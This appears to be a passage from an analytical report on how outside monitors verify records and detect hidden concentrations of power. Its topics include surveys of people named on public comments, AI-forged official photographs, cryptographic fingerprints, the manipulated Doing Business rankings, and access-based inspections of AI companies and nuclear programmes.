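5. Publish the number who denied it, the number who confirmed it and the number who never answered.

Suppose a monitor contacts 200 people whose names appear on public comments, 120 answer, and 70 of those, or 58 per cent, give or take 9 points, deny having written. The 80 who didn't answer may differ from those who did, because people may be keener to reply if somebody has misused their name, or less likely to reply if they have never heard of the issue. The share of false comments in the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 35 per cent (70 out of 200), if all 80 wrote their comments, to 75 per cent (150 out of 200), if none did.

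Contacting 2,000 people would not narrow that range if the same proportion stayed silent, but following up with those who didn't reply would. If a second attempt reached 40 of the 80 and 20 of them denied writing a comment, the range would shrink to between 45 and 65 per cent. A monitor who can't make a second attempt can still use the lower end of the original range. Even allowing for sampling error, more than a quarter of the comments would be false, which is reason enough to disregard the total.

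It is harder to show that a campaign is genuine than to discredit it. Suppose 120 of 200 sampled people answer, and only 3 deny writing the comments submitted in their names. False comments would make up 2.5 per cent of the answers, but up to 41.5 per cent of the sample could still be false, because the 80 people who did not answer may not have written theirs either.

Clevinger's objection that people forget is reasonable, but a monitor can measure how often they do. She can include in the survey some people whose comments are certainly genuine, such as those who also spoke at a public hearing, and see how many deny having written. If 5 per cent of genuine writers forget, the estimated share of fake comments falls from 58 per cent to about 56. If 20 per cent forget, it falls to about 48. Forgetting alone could explain the result only if more than half of genuine writers forgot.

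People who fear their government will tell its officials that they signed a petition praising it, even if they didn't, so the caller should be someone they have no reason to fear. Even then, they may not answer truthfully. The calls can expose stolen and invented names, but they can't show whether people signed willingly. The official who holds the list could also fabricate it or the results of the calls.

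Confirmed comments also do not show what the wider public thinks. A resident who read an AI-drafted letter and agreed to send it has expressed a real opinion. But if Clevinger's figures are right, about 4 per cent of the people his company approached sent a message, in a district with millions of residents. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, the board would have needed to poll randomly chosen households to learn whether most residents opposed the rules.

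## Authenticating records when AI can fabricate them

A monitor can check a letter to a regulator by calling the person who supposedly wrote it. Nobody outside a ministry or company can vouch in the same way for the minutes of a private meeting, an inspector's photograph or the log of a computer system. Monitors have trusted such records partly because they were hard to forge well, and AI makes forging them easier.

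### What AI changes about forgery

A large lie needs many supporting records. Suppose a ministry claims to have consulted a safety committee that never met. It needs minutes, invitations, expense claims and members' replies, with names and dates that match across all of them. If there are 40 such records and the forger has a 5 per cent chance of making a revealing slip in each, the chance of finishing without a slip is about 13 per cent. If software that can compare each new record with all the earlier ones cuts the chance of a slip to 0.5 per cent per record, the chance of finishing without one rises to about 82 per cent.

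Invented numbers have often exposed forgers too, as with the whole-number percentages from Russian polling stations and the first Venezuelan vote totals of July 2024. An ordinary computer program could have avoided both mistakes, and statisticians could simulate realistic data long before today's AI. AI now lets people with no statistical training do this and also produce matching letters and photographs. Passing a digit test, or any other check confined to one dataset, therefore means less than it used to, though data that fail are still suspicious.

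A forger can make records agree only with facts he knows or controls. Someone forging a committee's minutes may not know that the chairwoman was in hospital that day, or that the hotel where the committee supposedly met has no booking. Comparison with outside records should therefore keep most of its value. This is a general argument about forgery, though, and the forgeries exposed so far are much simpler than an invented archive.

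### Forgeries exposed in 2026

Residents of Jakarta report problems through a city app called JAKI. In April 2026, a complaint about illegal parking went viral because officials had answered it with AI-made photographs (Nurito, *Munjirin Asks OPD to Ensure Valid Completion of Reports at JAKI*, 2026). The office that gives such answers a final check admitted an error, according to Suciati's *Pramono Orders Inspection Over AI-Manipulated Reports on JAKI App* (2026). The city sent written reprimands to Kalisari district officials and banned AI-generated proof (Indonesian National Police, *Jakarta City Hall Reprimands Kalisari Officials Over AI-Generated Evidence*, 2026).

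Each complaint closed with a fake photograph also raises the official completion rate. VOI's *DKI Provincial Government Opens Channel for Complaints of JAKI Manipulation* reports that the city received 195,988 complaints in 2025 and counted 97.8 per cent as completed. A monitor could test that figure by visiting the sites of 300 randomly chosen closed complaints, or calling the complainants where the problem, such as a parked car, would have gone away anyway. If all 300 problems had been fixed, probably less than 1 per cent of all closures would be false.

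Jakarta instead plans to add software that detects AI images. Suppose 1 per cent of the photographs are fake, and the software catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of genuine ones. Among the 62,571 complaints of January to March 2026, with one photograph each, it would flag about 500 fakes and 1,240 genuine photographs. More than two-thirds of the officials whose photographs were flagged would be innocent, so the city should visit the site before punishing anyone.

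In the Indian city of Gurugram, an assistant sanitation inspector uploaded AI-made pictures of a clean site where rubbish still lay. His superiors discovered the fake after a complaint about the rubbish, and at an inquiry he admitted editing the photographs. Officials said he had been doing it for some time. ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues* (2026) also reports that a colleague used an app to falsify his location, so the attendance system logged him as present when he was absent. Neither man seems to have acted on his superiors' orders. Subordinates can falsify records that their superiors sincerely believe, as with the body counts in Vietnam.

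State media and national leaders have also published altered images. During the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the state-linked Tehran Times posted satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site was an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the position of the vehicles, and buildings had changed shape in the "after" picture. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a hidden watermark in images made by Google's AI, found one in the "after" picture. Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the base, so the forgery exaggerated or replaced evidence of a real event.

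On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had posted the same picture earlier that morning, but in her version Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral (CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*). Levy Armstrong then released her own video, according to Fortune (2026), and her lawyer, who was there, told The Intercept (2026) that she "definitely wasn't crying". If Noem had not posted first, the public would have had to rely on Levy Armstrong's own word and video.

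None of these cases shows a government using AI to invent its official statistics. The nearest is in the Chinese province of Henan, where the provincial committee of the China Democratic League, a minor party that accepts Communist rule, complained that several reports on public opinion contained AI-fabricated cases and data. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Undermines Public Opinion Reports in Henan* (2026) says people had submitted the reports without proper checks, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate deception. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. In India, opposition politicians allege that officials in Madhya Pradesh uploaded AI images of water conservation works in connection with a national award. According to the AI Incident Database, the officials replied that the award relied on verified data and field inspections, and that a few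 such images had appeared only on a separate educational site.

In the proven cases, people mostly exposed the forgery by comparing it with something the forger did not control, such as the rubbish itself or an earlier copy of the picture. But this list can't include forgeries that nobody has caught, and those may well be the ones with nothing independent to compare them with.

### What each defence proves

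Several defences rely on a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard formula. American Banker's *Why Commerce posted GDP data to nine blockchains* explains that even a slight change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, so an organisation can publish it while keeping the file secret.

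| Defence | How it works | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance metadata | A camera or program attaches details of a file's origin and edits, and seals them with a secret key | Nobody has changed the file since the holder of the key signed it | Whether somebody staged the scene or stole the key |
| Trusted timestamp | An outside service signs the file's fingerprint together with the time | The file existed by that time | When somebody made it, and whether its owner had other versions stamped too |
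| Published fingerprint | The owner publishes the fingerprint before anyone needs the file | The file has not changed since | Whether it was true |
| Append-only public log | Outsiders keep copies of a list in which changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint | Nobody has removed or rewritten an entry | Whether anybody left an event out |
| Independent archive | Somebody outside the watched actor's control saves copies | What the actor published, and when | What it never published |

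Missing provenance metadata is weak evidence of forgery, because screenshots and social media sites often strip it from genuine pictures. A SynthID watermark is good evidence that Google's AI made or altered an image, but its absence doesn't rule out other companies' tools, which leave no such mark.

An append-only log works best when an outsider knows what it should contain. Companies that issue the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites record them in public logs. In 2015 Google found in those logs that Symantec, a security company, had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google could tell because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A public log of government contracts would let suppliers check their own entries in the same way, but nobody would be looking for a contract that both sides wanted to hide.

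When the actor being monitored runs an archive, it can choose what to leave out. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) cites research by Liebman and colleagues on the selective deletion of criminal cases from China's public database of court judgments. Such deletions can make the collection misleading even if every remaining judgment is authentic. A monitor would need copies from before the deletions, just as Wolfers needed a public web archive to recover the American rules on scientific integrity.

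In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce calculated a fingerprint of its report on second-quarter growth and posted it to nine blockchains, which are public ledgers shared by many computers and hard to rewrite. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said this made "America's economic truth immutable". But the department had fingerprinted only the finished report, which was already public. Anyone can now show that a copy is authentic, but not that the survey answers and tax records behind it are. The fingerprint also can't show that the report is accurate. The department's press release gave the 3.3 per cent growth rate as growth "in July 2025", although the second quarter ended in June, and a fingerprint would have preserved the same mistake in the report.

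A fingerprint of the file would not have settled Trump's claim in November 2026 that an earlier growth figure was fake, because he was disputing the original number, not a later change to the file.

### A ministry that publishes a fingerprint on collection day

The method is more useful earlier in the process. Suppose a labour ministry surveys 10,000 people who are working or looking for work, and publishes the fingerprint of the complete file on the day the last answers arrive. The unemployment rate in the file is 14 per cent. A month later the minister sees the result and wants it to be 9 per cent.

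His officials would have to change the file to record 500 of the 1,400 unemployed people as employed. The file would then no longer match the fingerprint, and an auditor who gets access to the file would know within seconds. The auditor couldn't tell which answers they changed, or who did it, unless somebody kept a copy. The officials could instead change the definition of unemployment without touching the file, refuse to show the file to anyone, or say they have lost it.

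The people who collect the survey answers could also falsify them before publishing the file's fingerprint, and the file would still match it. AI makes this easier, because inventing thousands of believable households in an afternoon used to take many clerks. The monitor can therefore show that nobody changed the file after collection day, but not that the original answers were true.

Even so, the fingerprint makes lying harder, because officials have to choose their false figure before they know what tax receipts or a rival survey will show, and can't adjust it afterwards. The ministry could get around this by fingerprinting several versions of the file and later producing the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should announce in advance that each survey will have only one fingerprint, and publish that fingerprint in a public log.

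A second survey can test whether the answers were true. The ministry numbers the returns and publishes a separate fingerprint of each one. The monitor then draws 60 numbers at random, asks for those returns, and visits the respondents. If officials had falsified 500 of the 10,000 returns (5 per cent), the chance that at least one of the 60 would be false is about 95 per cent. The fingerprints prevent the ministry from correcting the 60 returns after it learns which ones the monitor chose.

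Some honest returns will disagree with what people say later, because people forget or change their minds about whether odd jobs count as work. The monitor should therefore check whether the errors mostly lower reported unemployment, just as the errors in Tanzania's tax data mostly hurt the opposition. If people are afraid to say that an official wrote down the wrong answer, the visits will not reveal it.

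### The liar's dividend

Realistic forgeries also help people who want to deny genuine evidence. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". In 2017, for instance, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Suspicion of forgery can hurt rulers too. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery, helped provoke a failed coup.

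Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version said nobody could tell what was true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

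When people had read about the scandal, both versions of the claim that it was fake raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In a summary for Brookings, a think tank, the researchers put the fall in opposition at 10 to 12 percentage points. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. In the one experiment where the researchers asked clearly whether the politician had made the remark, 44 per cent believed he had when he said nothing, and about 35 per cent when he called it fake. When people had seen a video, the claim helped him in only one of four tests. A fact-check could also remove the gain.

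In another of the experiments, calling the story fake worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Liars may therefore gain little from deepfakes that they could not already get by denying the story. However, Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may work better now that people expect fakes, though their experiments could not test this.

All this was before convincing video generators became widely available. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that denial now works against video too. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing each clip online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. People who then read a denial calling the clip a deepfake rated the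 two politicians' leadership 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

That gap overstates the dividend. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and apologising for being drunk at work is an admission that lowers anybody's rating. The researchers estimate that the belief that the clip was fake accounts for about 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, or a sixth. Still, people who read the deepfake claim became more likely to think a genuine video was fake, so a monitor can no longer assume that video will settle an argument.

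None of these experiments let people verify the evidence, and all of them concerned personal embarrassments. Evidence of hidden power is mostly documents and figures, which are probably closer to the written reports that people readily doubted. The Venezuelan tally sheets were hard to dismiss because the government's own witnesses also held copies. Before publishing an internal record, whoever obtains it should get a timestamp for the original file and find out who else has a copy.

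Careless handling of genuine footage can also give people who deny it a valid objection. Energy Daily's account of the disputed shooting of a man named Pretti, whom Trump administration officials had called a threat to officers, quotes a warning from NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation. NewsGuard warned that people who use AI to "enhance" witness footage can add faces and weapons that the original never showed. A monitor should always keep and publish the unenhanced original.

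A denial on its own should barely change a monitor's mind, because guilty and innocent people both deny things. Suppose a monitor thinks a document is 80 per cent likely to be genuine, and that 80 per cent of leaders would deny a genuine document and 99 per cent would deny a fake. A denial lowers that likelihood only to about 76 per cent. Governments also expose real fakes. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reports that China's internet authority listed the claim that 5.2 per cent of the post-1980 generation had died by 2024 among its top AI-generated fake stories. The authority may well be right, but it could put the same label on an accurate death rate, and readers without an independent source could not tell the difference.

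### Whether AI helps concealers or monitors more

AI arguably favours concealers because forging a consistent set of records now takes less time, less skill and fewer insiders, and anyone caught can dismiss the evidence as a deepfake. AI also makes it easier to produce material for "flooding", in which, as Talgatova describes it, a government buries a sensitive story under other material instead of deleting it.

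But monitors also have cheaper tools. MOE Colombia used software to read the Venezuelan tally sheets, and machine learning helped extend the record of night lights. Finding one contradiction among 10,000 documents used to take a team months. A single contradiction with no innocent explanation is enough to expose a forgery.

Figures from China's environment ministry are some evidence that detecting violations now takes less work. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that the ministry made nearly 40 per cent fewer on-site checks in 2025 but found problems at a higher rate, which officials attribute to satellites, AI and big-data algorithms. The higher rate proves little by itself, because inspectors who stop visiting clean factories will find problems more often. With 40 per cent fewer visits, the rate must rise by two-thirds for inspectors to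 find the same number of violations. Caixin says the ministry is finding more violations than before, but this relies on the ministry's account of its own performance.

People who monitor a government often depend on data that others can withhold. DW reports that many commercial satellite firms limited public access to their sharpest images during the Iran war to keep armies from using them for targeting, and that fabricated images circulated in their place.

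AI therefore probably helps the monitor where independent records exist, as they do for trade, elections, pollution and large buildings. It probably helps the concealer where one organisation holds every copy, as with the minutes of a secret committee or a frontier developer's log of who used its unreleased model. AI cannot help a monitor read records it does not have, and a log that the company produces a year later could be fabricated. A developer could remove part of that doubt at almost no cost by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of the log to a regulator every hour. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, so a company that refused would have to give a reason other than secrecy.

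## Choosing and combining indicators that are hard to manipulate

A fingerprint protects a record only after someone publishes the fingerprint, and most records of power will never have one. Monitors who can choose their indicators should therefore start with those that the government or firm they are watching would find hard to fake.

### What makes an indicator hard to fake

An indicator is manipulation-resistant if it is very hard for the actor to change without changing the thing it measures. This difficulty, represented by c in the model of costly distortion, is high when a lie needs many helpers, when an outsider keeps a record of the same event (as an exporting country does of goods that another government reports as imports), or when the event leaves a physical trace, such as a prison or a data centre.

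Some indicators are also hard to manipulate because an actor can fake them only by giving up some power. A president who wants to look constrained can easily get a flattering poll, but he can't fake losing an election and leaving office unless he actually leaves. Even a president's departure can mislead, though. In 2008 Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's limit on consecutive terms, became prime minister under an ally, and returned as president four years later.

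| Indicator | What faking it takes | Who else has a record | Physical trace | Does faking it cost the ruler power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's approval rating | Pressure on a polling firm | Rival pollsters, if he allows them | None | No |
| Number of opposition parties | A few compliant founders | Parties refused a licence | None | No |
| Value of imports | False entries at customs offices | Exporting countries | Ships and ports | No |
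| Size of the presidential guard | Hidden or disguised barracks | Satellite firms, builders | Buildings and vehicles | A little |
| Critical television news that reaches most homes | Letting it broadcast real criticism | Viewers | Transmitters | Yes |

An indicator can also be very hard to fake but only weakly related to power, as import totals are. When the stakes are high, though, a rough indicator can still be more accurate than a closer one that can be manipulated. In the earlier example of distorted reporting, high stakes cut a report's correlation with the truth to 0.45. An indicator that nobody can alter, with a steady correlation of 0.6, would then be the better guide.

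### Secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing afterwards

When every available indicator is easy to fake, the monitor has to make faking less worthwhile. Manheim discusses four ways to do this. His examples are mostly about teachers, academics and employees, but a monitor's verdict can also bring a government rewards such as loans and recognition.

A government can't target an indicator if it doesn't know that a monitor is using it. If it knows that lenders count court rulings against ministries, it can arrange to lose a few harmless cases. If it knows only that they care about independent courts, it has to guess what they count. But secret standards seem unfair, and outsiders can't check them. Over time, people also work out the measure from who gets rewarded, and the people who run it may reveal it, particularly if others judge them by the results. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy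 works best for a measure that is used once and then changed, like an exam paper. A government may also be able to discover the measure by having an intelligence service read the monitor's email.

A monitor can make gaming less profitable by waiting until a government has reported its data, then drawing at random the component of the rating that will count. Suppose a rating has five components, faking any one of them costs the government 3, and a good result is worth 10. If the government knows which component will count, it gains 7 by faking it. If the component is drawn afterwards, faking one brings in only 2 on average and still costs 3. However, the component drawn may be a poor guide that year, and a government that loses a loan on a draw will feel cheated. The method fails if the government can fake all five components for 6 with one order to the statistics office, because it then gains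 4 whichever one is drawn. It also fails if somebody rigs the draw, so an outsider should conduct it in public.

Diversification means using several measures at once, but a small set can still leave gaps. In Manheim's example, a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic has a reason to neglect art and science. A rating that covers only elections and courts leaves a ruler free to take over the television stations. Each added measure costs money, and the monitor has to work out how people could game it. Diversification fails when the same trick works on every measure. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on all the tests.

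Combining several measures into one score can hide inconsistencies between them. A country that scores 90 for elections and 10 for courts has the same average as one that scores 50 for both, but fair elections alongside captured courts are an odd combination that needs explaining. Publishing the scores separately lets readers see the mismatch.

Choosing the measure after the event also prevents a government from aiming at it, and lets the monitor discard any figure that somebody has visibly gamed. But feedback comes late, and a monitor who already has an opinion can pick whichever measure supports it. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting items on a list published in advance, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in the result. The monitor could also announce beforehand that a lottery will make the choice.

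### When the monitor has to justify a secret indicator

A monitor who accuses a government of hiding its power has to let others check the accusation. They can't do that while her indicator is secret, and secrecy also makes it easier for a monitor to hide bias. Manheim notes that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private ones.

The conflict is smaller if the secrecy is temporary. Before the year begins, the monitor writes down what she will count and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. At the end of the year she publishes the file with her results, so anyone can confirm that she didn't change her criteria after seeing the data. She should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, because otherwise the government could hash likely lists until one matched.

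If she has twelve indicators and reveals three a year, she will run out in four years, unless some are still hard to fake once the government knows about them. She should also promise in advance to publish only one fingerprint a year, as with a ministry's survey file.

The acceptable amount of secrecy also depends on how the result will be used. A newspaper can use an undisclosed indicator to decide where to send a reporter, because the reporter's findings will need their own evidence. A lender that cancels a loan should base the decision on evidence that the government can see and dispute.

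### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose each of three indicators misses hidden concentration of power 40 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. If one ministry supplies the data for all three and can falsify them together, so that they all miss it whenever one does, the chance that all three miss it is still 40 per cent. The table uses these illustrative numbers and adds intermediate cases.

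| Indicators | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 40% |
| Three, all fed by one ministry | 40% |
| Ten, when the ministry can blind them all at once in 30% of cases | 30% |
| Three, two fed by one ministry and one independent | 16% |
| Two, independent | 16% |
| Three, independent | 6.4% |

The row with ten indicators is probably the most realistic. However good the indicators otherwise are, adding more cannot bring the chance of missing below 30 per cent, because the ministry can still keep them all from detecting anything. Adding one weak indicator outside the ministry's reach would help more than adding a hundred within it.

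Using more indicators also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent indicators wrongly suggests hidden concentration in 10 per cent of honest countries, at least one will raise a false alarm in about 27 per cent of them. Requiring two of the three to raise an alarm reduces false alarms to about 3 per cent, but the monitor then misses about 35 per cent of the real cases. A monitor can use both rules, investigating further after one alarm and making a public accusation only after two.

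Indicators from different publishers may not be independent, because several organisations may repeat the same data. The monitor should trace each figure back to whoever first recorded it and ask whether one instruction could change them all. For example, night lights provide an outside check on a growth estimate, but a second estimate does not if both start from the government's own investment figures. Two indicators probably share a weakness if both looked normal in countries where concealment later came to light.

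### Counting facts or asking experts

Monitors disagree about whether to rely on facts that anyone can count or on expert judgement. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at countable signs of democracy, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how large their majorities are. They found little evidence that democracy had declined globally over the previous decade, although ratings based on expert judgement had fallen. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic.

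Carl Henrik Knutsen and nine colleagues replied on behalf of one such rating, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which usually asks at least five experts each question about each country. They argued that countable facts cover too little of what democracy means, that choosing which facts to count also takes judgement, and that growing pessimism among experts did not explain V-Dem's results. They help run V-Dem, so they were defending their own work, but they also know best how it corrects for strict and lenient experts.

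Factual indicators are usually easier to game when the list of them is public. A ruler can hold every election on time, win 58 per cent instead of 90, and ruin a newspaper with tax inspections instead of jailing its editor. Little and Meng could not rule out that leaders had switched to such subtler methods, but thought the evidence did not justify assuming it. Whether the ruling party loses elections is much harder to game than their other indicators, because a party can't fake a defeat without leaving office. However, elections are rare, and a popular party may win several in a row honestly.

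Experts can notice the tax inspections, and their judgments follow no formula that a ruler could game. But officials can flatter experts, offer them access, or frighten those who live in the country, and an expert's impression can't be checked the way a vote count can. Experts also read the same newspapers and one another's work, so five of them may provide far fewer than five independent judgments. They are therefore likely to share mistakes even if nobody is trying to mislead them.

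A monitor can make expert judgement easier to check by asking experts to name the event behind each change of score. An expert who lowers a country's score for press freedom should be able to name, for example, a newspaper that was inspected. If several experts lower the score and none can name an event, the change may reflect their mood. If the factual indicators stay good while the experts keep naming new incidents, the ruler has probably learned which facts foreign monitors count.

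### How pressure reached the makers of an index

An indicator produced by outsiders can still be manipulated if the outsiders are not independent. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments lobbied for high ranks. The World Bank paused the report after staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020. It abandoned *Doing Business* in September 2021, on the day it released an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale (World Bank, 2021). *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

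In October 2017 the final draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have raised China to 70th. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. Staff also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have raised other countries' ranks.

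A small group of managers then looked for data points open to "reasonable question" that they could alter with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes, which put China in 78th place again.

A reader comparing the two published reports would have seen no change in China's rank and had no reason for suspicion. But on 16 October, three days before the managers changed the data, a manager had approved a version for printing that ranked China 85th. If a fingerprint of that version's tables had been published that day, it would not have matched the final tables.

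Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by the time the investigators reported, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their account of her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered illegitimate changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

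Machen and colleagues concluded that, for the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, a senior official at the Bank, had staff raise Saudi Arabia's score so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. They also found that he withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan and brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower that country's score. Djankov said he suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts who supplied the data, and that the new method was more accurate. A staff check had confirmed most of the reforms. His suspicion may still have been reasonable, but because he brought the change forward after learning its effect, outsiders could not tell whether he was correcting the score or acting on a grudge.

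The investigators also asked why the staff went along. Many feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts would have lost the right to stay in the United States. Much of the procedure was unwritten, so an employee who objected had no rule to point to. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their *Doing Business* results, so it had an interest in its clients rising in the rankings. Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

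The distorted *Doing Business* data also went into the economic freedom indices of two think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute, so a monitor who found that all three indices agreed was partly reading the same numbers three times. Bridges and Woolcock warn that exposing one manipulated indicator can also damage trust in honest work done alongside it.

### What the World Bank changed

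The Bank's new index, Business Ready, has several protections that its predecessor lacked. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, the index gives no overall score for a country, publishes all its detailed data with tools for recalculating the results, and keeps a record of changes. Three to five private experts usually answer each questionnaire, and the team scores the middle answer. Governments may answer too, but only as a check. The World Bank also tested whether others could reproduce the 2025 results, and published fingerprints of the data files, including those it does not release publicly.

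Business Ready sorts countries into five equal groups on each topic. If *Doing Business* had done the same with its 190 economies, each group would have held 38. The 78th and 85th places would have been in the third group, so nobody would have gained by moving China between them. But a move to 76th would have put China in the second group, so a monitor should expect the strongest lobbying over countries near a boundary.

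Using the median of the experts' answers as the score also helps, because a single extreme answer can shift an average. To push the median outside the range of the honest answers, a government would have to corrupt three of five experts, or two of three. But when the government's answers differ from the experts', the Bank asks the experts to review theirs, and a lawyer who needs the ministry's goodwill may take that as a hint to change them.

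The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) states that in the global index only the experts can change their answers. The subnational studies, which compare cities within a country, are less protected from manipulation. A government usually requests the study, may pay for it, and helps choose the cities and topics. Bank staff can also alter the recorded answers, though they must follow written rules and document any change to the results. A monitor should therefore trust the global index more than a city study commissioned by the government it describes.

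### Four indicators for one president

Suppose a foreign watchdog follows an invented president who is in his second and last permitted term and may be preparing to stay. The watchdog decides against using his approval rating, the growth rate and the number of registered parties, because he could change any of them without giving anything up. It chooses these four:

| Indicator | Where the evidence comes from | What faking it would take | What it misses |
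|---|---|---|---|
| What has happened to the five people most likely to beat him | Their families, lawyers and foreign diplomats | Letting them campaign freely | Rivals too frightened to come forward |
| His defeats on a list of things he badly wants | Court rulings and votes in parliament | Accepting defeats that hurt him | Decisions that never reach a court or parliament |
| Barracks and vehicles of the presidential guard | Images from several satellite firms | Hiding the guard or basing it elsewhere | Whether the regular army is loyal to him |
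| Share of polling stations where opposition witnesses keep a signed tally sheet | The witnesses' own copies from local elections | Letting witnesses keep true copies | Pressure on voters before polling day |

These four sources are not fully independent, because the president could order the same judges to disqualify his rivals and to rule in his favour. The watchdog therefore counts the rows on rivals and defeats as one source, which leaves three. If each source misses a hidden plan 40 per cent of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for four independent sources.

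The watchdog can publish most of its method, because the president gains little from knowing that it counts tally sheets. It picks the polling stations at random after each vote. It keeps secret its list of the things he wants, publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list until the end of the year, so that he can't stage defeats on matters it has left out. It has to keep the names of the five rivals secret for longer, because publishing them would tell him whom to arrest.

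Manheim advises planning from the start to revisit any set of measures. In this set, the satellite count of barracks will probably become outdated first. If drones and AI surveillance took over much of the guard's work, fewer barracks would no longer mean a weaker guard. The watchdog would then do better to count the president's imports of drones and computing hardware, using records from the countries that sell them.

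## Obtaining access through inspections, audits and protected informants

The watchdog in the last example can judge its president from satellite images and witnesses' tally sheets. No similar evidence exists for an AI model that a company has never released or a laboratory that a government has never declared, so the monitor has to get inside the company or laboratory, or hear from someone who is already there.

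### What access adds, and why anyone grants it

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that its public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate from test scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

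Access didn't make every number reliable. In interviews and informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports can be wrong. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

A state defeated in war may have no choice about letting inspectors in. Other states and companies want something in return, such as nuclear technology or a reprieve from stricter laws. An honest company or government may also need an outsider to vouch for it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. But a company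 or government with something to hide can also agree to inspections if it controls what the visitors see, just as rulers who plan to cheat invite election observers. The terms of access are therefore better evidence of whether it is hiding something than its agreement to be inspected.

### How nuclear inspections changed after Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For two decades, the inspectors mostly measured the nuclear material that governments had declared, to check that none had gone missing.

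Iraq passed these checks throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre they had been visiting regularly. They had checked the buildings with declared material and had no routine right to look in the others. An Iraqi defector helped by describing an enrichment method that Western experts had thought obsolete. When inspectors went to find the equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads while trucks carried it away.

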